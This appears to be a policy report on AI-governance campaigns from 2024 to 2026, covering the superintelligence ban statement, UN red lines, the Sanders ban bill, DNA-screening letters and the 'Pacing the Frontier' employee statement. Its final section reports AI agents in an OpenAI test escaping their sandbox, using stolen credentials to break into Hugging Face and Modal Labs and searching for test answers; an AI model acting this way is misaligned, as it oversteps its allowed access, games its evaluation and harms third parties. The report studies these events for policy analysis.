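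The landmine treaty is a poor precedent for a treaty on frontier AI. A country that gives up its mines makes its own fields safer, even if the great powers keep theirs. Only a few companies can build frontier models, and most are in the United States or China, so a treaty without those two countries would leave out most of the developers it was meant to restrain. The Cold War treaties are a better precedent because the rivals signed them. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, but they announced no way to check that either side was complying.

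### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared on 22 October 2025. It describes superintelligence as AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which many leading companies say they want to build within the next decade. The institute's 2023 letter had asked for a pause of at least six months, but the 2025 statement calls for an open-ended prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The institute still welcomed other uses of AI, saying in its press release that AI tools could help solve some of the world's most pressing problems.

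The signers did not say how to test whether either condition had been met. They left open what share of scientists would make a consensus, whether the public meant Americans or everyone, and who would decide. The ban is also hard to apply because it covers development. It would have to stop a company before the forbidden system existed, when nobody could yet know whether it would outperform all humans.

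The institute replies that the text is meant to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The extinction statement served the same purpose in 2023. The institute also released a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is "provably safe and controllable", while 5 per cent wanted it as soon as possible. The poll is weaker evidence of support for a legal ban than it appears, because most people will agree that something dangerous should be made safe first.

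The signers were an unusually varied group. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama, also signed, as did Bengio, Steve Wozniak and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who writes on the ethics of technology. Republicans and Democrats who liked the idea could each cite a signer from their own party.

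Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, reported more than 29,000 signatures within days of the launch. The institute's page lists an undated total of 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. In March 2026 the institute repeated the demand in a longer text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which more than a million people had signed by September. That declaration also included demands for safety tests of consumer products and criminal liability for executives, so its total does not measure support for the ban alone.

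Hardly anyone running an AI laboratory signed the Statement. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had all signed the extinction statement in 2023, but did not sign this one. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, was one of the few signers still working at a laboratory. By signing, Altman would have called for a ban on something his company was openly trying to build, whereas he had made no commitment by signing the 2023 statement.

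### The United Nations, Delhi and the 2026 deadline

The organisers of the red lines call hoped that the UN's new scientific panel on AI would publish a brief on clear, verifiable red lines, and that governments would endorse some initial ones at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. Under their plan, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would then agree on a set in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would take up a resolution or a group of willing states would start treaty talks. Even if every step had succeeded, negotiations would only have been starting when the signers' deadline for enforceable limits passed.

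The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* reports that its organisers had engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops by mid-2026. The same six dangers came up at each workshop, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The organisers see this as a sign of growing agreement, but because they arranged the workshops themselves, it is weak evidence of what governments would accept.

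The organisers' account mentions a meeting they held in Delhi during the summit, but no red line that governments endorsed there, no brief from the UN panel, and no state that had adopted a line because of the call. Campaigners are unlikely to leave out such successes, so there had probably been none by then. The organisers wrote the account before the Geneva meeting, so it does not show whether the Dialogue took up their proposal.

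The clearest institutional result was at UNESCO, where a network of academics and civil society groups formed a subgroup on red lines. Its members can draft red lines but cannot adopt them for any government. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began listing ways AI could help someone make chemical weapons. The red lines organisers think this work could become the basis for a red line, though they do not claim to have prompted it.

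By autumn 2026, an agreement that included the United States looked very unlikely. In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, as Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. His Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licences for new models, which the organisers had expected national regulators to issue. The United States and China agreed that month to hold talks on AI, but not to enforceable limits.

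### Senator Sanders's bill

On 3 September 2026, Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day.

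The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, so it goes further than the Statement, whose signers had named conditions for lifting their ban. It would also pause work on less powerful systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, the figure the EU's AI Act uses for systemic risk. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. Afterwards, companies would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release.

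The pause is the part of the bill that best meets the three requirements of a red line. Officials can check whether a developer has crossed a compute threshold, and the penalties are severe. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate. The department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide.

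The permanent ban is less clear. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published with the announcement, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. A prosecutor could have argued that Astra was already illegal under that definition. By 23 September the sponsors had narrowed the definition to AI that exceeds people across most domains, according to their release, which the Orlando Advocate published as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The definition also covers AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

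The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to give uplift in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The weapons criterion is close to the red lines example, and "uplift" is a better concept than "facilitate", though officials would still have to decide how much uplift is too much. The deception criterion may be far too broad. The 2025 red lines call said that some advanced systems were already behaving deceptively, so a strict reading could ban models that millions of people use.

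Some employees of AI labs supported the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should take the gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. He said he was not speaking for his employer.

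Most of the critics whose views were reported objected to what a ban would sacrifice. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF (2026), called it a "profound mistake" that would give up medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower prices. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Casar said that people in the technology industry had also objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls, but the pause would take effect whether or not other countries joined.

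Sanders and Casar credited neither of the 2025 texts in their releases of 3 and 23 September. In both, they cited AI agents that had hacked into other companies' systems. In the 3 September release, they also cited AI companies' broken promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reported that Sanders separately quoted the warning that more than 1,000 AI company staff had signed in July.

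Sanders knew of the Statement, however. In March 2026 he had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public. Its findings quote the Statement's demand in full and attribute it to Hinton, Bengio and other technology leaders, but don't name the Statement. They also quote the 2023 pause letter by name. This is a documented citation by a lawmaker, the second level on the scale of effects. The citation makes it plausible that the Statement gave Sanders the idea of a ban, but the summer's incidents better explain why he proposed one in September.

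Both versions of the ban bill were still in committee in November. Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December and plans to reintroduce his version in the session that begins in January 2027, according to Common Dreams (2026). Even if Congress passed it, Trump could veto it.

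## Scientists' and executives' letters on biological weapons, 2024 and 2026

Two letters about biological weapons called for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what they sell and who is buying it. This was a more ordinary request than that of the 2025 campaigners, who wanted limits that nobody yet knows how to define. In March 2024, scientists who design proteins with AI promised to buy only from suppliers that make these checks. In June 2026, the heads of the leading AI laboratories asked Congress to make the checks compulsory. Congress had not done so by mid-November, although the White House had by then tightened the rules for researchers who receive federal money.

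### Why the letters concern DNA orders

An AI model produces text and computer files, so a person has to make a toxin or virus from a design before it can hurt anyone. For most people, that means buying synthetic DNA. The scientists who signed in 2024 wrote, in a passage quoted by The Decoder, that "no computationally designed protein can cause real-world harm unless it is physically produced". Cells build proteins by following instructions in DNA, so a researcher who wants to test a new protein usually orders the DNA for it from a specialist company. Many of these companies also sell RNA, a closely related molecule. DNA and RNA are both called nucleic acids.

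DNA suppliers are also few enough for a government to check, and each has a business address, a list of customers and physical orders to deliver. AI use is harder to monitor because millions of people use the models, and anyone can download some of them and run them without the developer seeing the questions. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between knowing how to make something dangerous and being able to make it.

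Suppose a university laboratory orders DNA for a vaccine project. The supplier's software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a harmful virus, so a match does not prove bad intent. The supplier should also keep a record of the order so that investigators can trace the material back to the buyer, even if the order looked harmless at the time.

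In the United States, most of this screening has been voluntary. Suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on common safeguards, and most commercial suppliers have joined. Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, still considers the system "largely an honor system" (Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). He explains that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a firm that skips it may win the business.

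A law could fix that problem, but screening has other gaps. Software that checks for similarity to known threats works less well on harmful sequences that AI has redesigned to look unfamiliar but keep their function. Laboratories with benchtop synthesisers can make DNA on the premises, so no supplier sees an order. American law also has limited reach abroad, and about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk.

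Some of the strongest supporters of screening share these worries. The founders of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, signed the June 2026 letter. Its staff members Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that advances in AI agents and laboratory methods may have left many current screening practices inadequate. They hope that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being a robust defence.

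### The protein designers' promise

The 2024 letter came from scientists whose own tools had caused some of the concern. Protein designers invent proteins for medicines, vaccines and industrial enzymes, and AI has made the work much faster and opened it to many more laboratories. In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety. According to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, the discussions there led to *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*, which the scientists published on 8 March 2024.

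Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024) reported that more than 90 researchers had signed the text when it came out. A week later, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) listed 154 signers from 28 countries, and by April 2025 there were 186. The signers included Nobel laureate Frances Arnold, Harvard geneticist George Church, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and the institute's director, David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry later in 2024. Yann LeCun, who had not signed the 2023 extinction statement, supported this one. According to GeekWire, the early signers included no one from Google DeepMind, a leader in the field. Two of its researchers had signed by April 2025.

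These signers made promises about their own work, whereas most of the other letters in this report asked others to act. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes the signers as leaders of research teams. Team leaders can usually decide where their laboratories buy DNA and whether to release new software, so the signers were in a position to keep their promises. They did not commit their universities or companies to anything.

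The most concrete of their ten commitments was to obtain DNA only from suppliers that show they follow the industry's screening standards. They also promised to help improve screening, to look for serious risks in their own software, and to report worrying research. If they could not resolve a serious risk before releasing a program, they could limit who received it. But they believed the benefits of existing protein-design tools "far outweigh the potential for harm", and they warned against exaggerating the risks as an excuse for limiting open science.

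Each signer decides how to carry out the commitments, no one is assigned to check compliance, and there is no penalty for breaking them. The text suggests measures that would have made the promise on DNA easier to check, such as a shared list of approved suppliers, or journals refusing to publish work unless the researchers bought from an approved supplier.

There appears to be no public count of how many signers have kept the promise. Most suppliers had already joined the consortium, so many signers could probably keep it without changing anything. A survey of signers' purchases before and after March 2024 would show how many kept the promise and whether it changed what they bought, and would not be difficult to do.

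There is better evidence that the group kept working on the problem. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) describes a meeting of scientists and policymakers on the commitments, with a workshop the following day. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, a report from a January 2025 workshop that built on the commitments, recommended work on screening that remains effective against AI-designed sequences. Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft researcher who had signed, was the first author of an October 2025 study in *Science* on strengthening screening against protein-design tools. The signers had promised to support this kind of work, though Wittmann might well have done it anyway.

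The promise to check software before release seems to have had less effect on the field. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities warned in 2026 that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. This shows the weakness of a voluntary pledge, which leaves out everyone who chooses not to sign. It is not evidence that any signer broke the promise, because these developers may never have made it.

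### American rules before June 2026

For more than a decade the US government only recommended screening. The health department published guidance for suppliers in 2010 and updated it in 2023, but suppliers were free to ignore it, as CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* explains. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI put some pressure on them by making federal research funding conditional on buying DNA from suppliers that screen. The White House published the detailed framework in April 2024.

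This put the duty on the buyer. A university with a federal grant would have to choose a supplier that screened, but a start-up with private investors could buy from anyone.

In May 2025, after revoking Biden's order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. It gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework. In *Executive order on safety and security in biological research holds promise*, the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, which also works on biological threats, welcomed the plan to strengthen screening. But the office missed its deadline, and it still had not published a replacement ten months later, when the chief executives wrote to Congress.

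A Senate bill would make sellers responsible for screening orders, whether they come from start-ups or universities. Tom Cotton formally introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026 and announced it the following week, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The bill would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules for companies that make and sell synthetic DNA or RNA. BillTrack50 (2026) notes that it would also cover companies that produce and distribute synthesis equipment. The sponsors included an exemption for clearly harmless material, Mint reported.

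### The letter to Congress

Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter published on 4 June 2026. It had 69 signers at first, according to the newsletter in which Congress's commission on emerging biotechnology promoted it (NSCEB, 2026). Nearly 60 more people signed later.

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed the 2026 letter, the first text they had signed together since the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, also signed, as did Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, though none of Meta's leaders had signed in 2023. Baker and Horvitz, who had made the protein designers' promise, signed too, along with executives from the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience, Ansa and ATUM.

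Some of the other signers are more surprising. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book critical of exaggerated claims about AI. Nathan Lambert and Aviya Skowron work on open models, whose supporters had fought SB 1047, and Alex Tabarrok is an economist at the Mercatus Center. Their support suggests that people could accept screening without accepting the chief executives' view of AI. The signers themselves wrote that the case for screening did not depend on "any particular view of AI" because governments and scientists had recognised it for decades.

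The signers asked Congress to act that session to require checks on sequences and customers before any order ships. The requirement would also cover manufacturers of synthesis machines, and suppliers would have to record their orders and the sequence data. The signers also suggested that states consider their own rules and base them on existing federal and industry guidelines, to avoid "a patchwork of conflicting laws". Jason Kwon of OpenAI had used much the same phrase in 2024 to argue against California's SB 1047. By signing in 2026, he accepted state laws as long as they followed a common standard.

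The letter's signatories asked nothing of AI developers. ChinaTalk points out that screening costs developers little because the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers. This probably made it easier for rival companies to agree, and it somewhat supports the charge that executives gain from such letters. The AI lab employees who supported SB 1047 in 2024 had also warned about biological weapons, but they wanted to impose duties on their own employers.

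### The executive order of the same week

Two days before the letter appeared, Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) summarises it as an effort to strengthen cyber defences and work with industry on deploying AI securely. The order does not regulate DNA suppliers. It invites developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

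The arrangement is voluntary, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that the order forbids anyone to interpret it as a licensing requirement. According to the same report, the arrangement applies to models above a certain level of cyber capability, so a model that was unusually helpful in biology but poor at hacking would seem to fall outside it.

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but decided he did not like parts of it. His change of mind reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other people in the industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). TVN24's *Apel branży AI w sprawie broni biologicznej*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that on the day between the order and the letter, Altman met White House officials and members of Congress to discuss a separate OpenAI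 proposal for stricter duties on model developers. The order met none of the letter's demands, and Trump had signed it before the letter was public.

### Cost and the definition of danger

TVN24 also reported that opponents of a screening law warned compliance costs could hurt new companies. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, is a former AI adviser to the Trump administration and works at the Foundation for American Innovation. He answered that the cost was worth paying given the damage a biological weapon could do, according to VnEconomy's *Hàng loạt CEO AI kêu gọi luật chống lại vũ khí sinh học*.

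Ball is probably right about the overall balance, but that does not help a small supplier that has to pay for software and trained staff before it has many customers. Exempting small suppliers would be a mistake, because buyers with bad intentions would then turn to them. Cheap shared tools are a better answer. Tessa Alexanian of Sentinel Bio spent several years building a screening tool that suppliers can use and adapt freely.

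The opponents also argued that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective. A list of known pathogens is simple to apply but misses new designs. A rule based on what a sequence does would catch more of them, but the supplier would have to judge the function of something it may never have seen. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, described this difficulty when a federal standard was about to change from screening sequences by resemblance to screening them by function, on 13 October 2026. The government had promised guidance before that date but had published none with eleven days left.

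A poor definition of a dangerous sequence would inconvenience most customers more than it would stop them, since suppliers normally ask questions about a suspicious match before refusing an order. Suppliers have more reason to worry, because they need to know what counts as dangerous if the law punishes them for missing it. The June signers left that definition to legislators and regulators.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) points to a further risk, regulatory capture, in which the companies under a rule gain too much control over it. This is a reasonable concern when established suppliers are asking for the law. A standard that suited the software Twist or Ansa already uses would put competitors at a disadvantage without necessarily catching more of the dangerous orders. Hopkins also sees a possible benefit for other countries. If foreign suppliers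 had to screen orders to sell to American customers, many might adopt the practice without waiting for a treaty.

### Evidence that AI provides biological uplift

The signers' claims about the evidence were more cautious than some headlines about the signers. They wrote that the evidence on present-day threats was "genuinely mixed", and claimed only a "real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. The virology test scores they cited do not measure how much AI adds to a person's ability to make such weapons.

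Hong and colleagues tested for uplift directly in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models and the rest with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it, or roughly four people against five if the groups were about the same size. The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks, but with so few successes in either group, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit.

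The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 could not turn an average beginner into a competent virologist. Laboratory work depends partly on practice, which written advice cannot replace. But the models in the trial were about a year old when the chief executives signed their letter, and AI had improved a great deal by then. Someone would need to repeat the experiment with newer models, and preferably more people, to see whether the result still holds.

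On 10 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five cases between December and August in which people used its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which makes a virus more dangerous in order to study it. Anthropic concluded that state actors of concern were involved in significant research with both peaceful and military uses, and routinely got round its access controls. Bettelheim and Owens reported that it did not treat the cases as evidence of "the imminence of biological threats".

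These cases show that people with relevant skills want to use the models for risky work. They do not measure uplift, because nobody compared what the researchers could do with and without Claude, Anthropic's model. The researchers also differ from the novices in the trial. A state programme may be able to make its own DNA, so compulsory screening would probably do less to stop it than to stop an amateur who has to order DNA from a company.

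Surveys show that the worry is widespread. In an Institute for Security and Technology survey, also reported by Bettelheim and Owens, 70 per cent of more than 100 national security experts thought AI meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. In another survey, described in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 272 researchers put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 12 per cent, with a catastrophe defined as more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. Axios also found that almost every AI leader its reporters asked in private named a deadly pathogen as their greatest fear. These private answers are some evidence that the chief executives meant what they signed, but none of the figures is based on observing laboratory work.

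Williams (2026) reports in *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* that experts also disagree about how fast the danger is growing and what to do about it. Biologists who think present safeguards are enough can cite the Hong trial and the difficulty of the work. Axios acknowledged that engineering a truly new pathogen still takes rare expertise, special equipment and years of failed experiments. Many suppliers already screen their orders, and AI companies have added restrictions on dangerous biological questions. The protein designers held a similar view in 2024. They were confident that the benefits of their tools far outweighed the harm, although they too wanted better screening.

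This is a good argument against panic, but a weaker one against the law the June signers wanted. Even if AI gives beginners no help, a trained scientist can still order from a supplier that does not screen orders, as was possible before ChatGPT. A screening law would be worth having for that reason alone, provided the cost stays low. The uncertainty about AI matters more for how quickly Congress should act. The signers thought the need was urgent because models were improving so fast. Their forecast was plausible, but they had no measurements to support it.

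### What followed the letter

The first clear official use of the letter came within three weeks. On 24 June, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, quoted its warning about knowledge barriers in a letter to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. Ossoff pointed out that more than 400 days had passed since Trump ordered a new screening framework, asked whether one existed, and requested an answer by 17 July. His use of the open letter to press the government puts it at least on the second level of the scale of effects, citation by officials.

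Dir.bg's *OpenAI и Anthropic*, an undated Bulgarian article, says that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote to the same White House office with Microsoft's support, but this should not count as a separate letter. The article names no signers, links to no text and gives no source. It also attributes to the companies demands that the June signers never made, such as outside audits of AI models and a system limiting the most capable biological models to licensed researchers. The writer may have confused the June letter with Ossoff's, which quoted it and did go to the science office.

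The White House issued its new policy on 5 November, fifteen months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will test the screening systems and maintain the list of dangerous sequences.

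The policy also closes part of the gap around benchtop synthesisers. A machine must not run a job unless an approved screening system has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation could count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

For federally funded laboratories, this is close to what the June signers asked for, but Trump had ordered the policy thirteen months before they wrote. The letter and Ossoff's questions may have encouraged officials to finish a document that was already very late, but no public record yet shows this. Monrad and colleagues thanked supporters inside and outside government without mentioning the letter, which two of Sentinel Bio's founders had signed.

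It also leaves out the buyers who made a law necessary in the first place. The table shows whom each set of rules covers.

| Rules | Who is covered | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Health department guidance of 2010, updated in 2023 | Suppliers that choose to follow it | Never binding |
| Biden framework of 2024 | Buyers with federal research money | Replaced by the November policy |
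| White House policy of November 2026 | Buyers with federal life sciences money, and the suppliers they use | Issued, with full effect from October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | Companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA, and makers of synthesis equipment, whoever the buyer is | Pending in Congress |

A supplier with only private customers does not have to follow the November policy and can save the cost of screening. A later president could also change the policy without Congress's approval, and the standards agency's role depends on funding.

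Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could fill the gap. Neither had passed by 12 November, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged the sponsors to combine them and aim for a law early in the next Congress, evidently not expecting one before the current term ended in January 2027. Unless Congress acted in its last weeks, the June signers' request for action that session would have failed. A privately funded buyer in the United States can still order DNA from a supplier that does not check what the sequence is or who wants it.

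## The July 2026 employee statement "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A week later, 1,134 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development. Unlike the chief executives' letter of the previous month, which concerned the sale of DNA, the statement addressed the signers' own work. By December, Anthropic had postponed training a new model and OpenAI had proposed limits on how intelligent AI should become, but neither company is known to have cited the statement as its reason.

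### The break-in and the older idea of pacing

OpenAI had been measuring how well two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system, could attack software. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models escaped the closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and look for the test answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the agents also got into a second company, Modal Labs. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

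The signers' request predated the break-in, which gave them a concrete case. In early June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had warned that people might lose control of AI systems able to build their own successors. According to Axios, Anthropic was the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. That month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared politicians to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The break-in may still explain why so many people were willing to sign.

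### The text, sentence by sentence

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, reproduces the full seven-sentence statement. The signers begin by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but that nobody can guarantee this. Nate Soares of MIRI, an institute that has long warned about advanced AI, found that far too mild. He wrote that some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and others at more than 90 per cent, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would close at once. He has a point, but the mild opening allowed people to sign who expect AI to turn out well and only want a precaution in case it doesn't.

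The signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress. Their main worry is a "real risk" that AI improves too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. This is the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable ones. For example, a model might write and run the experiments needed to train its successor, which would then do the same job faster and better.

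The signers had some evidence for this. Anthropic had disclosed in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code. But writing code is only part of research, and a company can produce much more code without making its models much better. The Institute for Progress, one of the think tanks behind the DNA letter, examined the signers' claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues). It found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thought it less clear how much this would speed up improvements in AI's abilities or cause severe risks.

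Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had let METR's researchers study its internal data and interview its staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the increase was due to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This supports the signers' view of the direction of events, although a doubling of the rate of improvement in a year is still far from progress that nobody can follow.

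In the fourth sentence, the signers give their reason for wanting a slowdown, writing that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Soares complained that "emerging risks" is ambiguous, since a reader may think of agents that break into other companies, while some signers mean machines that replace humanity. thezvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but defends it because a clearer one would have attracted fewer signatures. A government planning for such a slowdown would still need to know which danger it was for. Fixing a faulty test environment might take weeks, while learning to control an AI system more intelligent than its makers could take many years.

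The signers then say that the obstacle is competitive pressure on every company and country, and that the world has no technical or governance tools for slowing everyone at once. Their only request comes in the last sentence, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signers present this as an extension of existing work to monitor the release of new models, probably meaning the Trump administration's recent interventions. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it. Rules about releases would not be enough for the signers' purpose, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. One of the two models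 in the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

The signers wanted to be able to slow down later, with an outside party to support them. They did not ask anyone to start now, and unlike the 2023 pause letter, their statement named no length of time or threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that he had spoken to many of the signers and that "they don't want a pause".

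### Why a company would not slow down alone

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI would both like to wait three months before training their next models. If both wait, they have more time for safety work and neither falls behind. If only Anthropic waits, OpenAI releases the better model and takes some of its customers. Anthropic therefore does better commercially by going ahead, whatever OpenAI does, and the same reasoning applies to OpenAI. So neither company waits, although both would have preferred that both did.

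Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, writes that a company that holds back risks losing investors and its best researchers as well as customers. In 2025, OpenAI wrote this competitive pressure into its own policy, giving itself the right to relax some safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* that the companies belonged to the people complaining and that "They could just stop." He was right about short delays. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had made OpenAI pause training, and Anthropic postponed a training run in the autumn. But Amodei later pointed out that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that Chinese models seldom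 trail them by more than six to twelve months. On those figures, a company could delay for a few weeks and keep most of its lead, but a year's delay would erase the lead. The signers' argument applies mainly to longer slowdowns, which would also leave time for difficult research.

Competition law is another reason to involve a government. An agreement between rivals to delay their products may look like a cartel. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, named antitrust as one of the difficulties in coordinating a slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the arrangements voluntarily before the government stepped in. Even a voluntary agreement, however, might need official permission.

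The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed themselves down. The signers' answer, that the effort should be "international", is incomplete because they did not say what China would gain or how anyone would persuade it to take part. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with and that many other countries would follow. Starting there is more practical than starting with a treaty among all governments, but the two countries would still need a way to check on each other.

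### What verification tools would have to do

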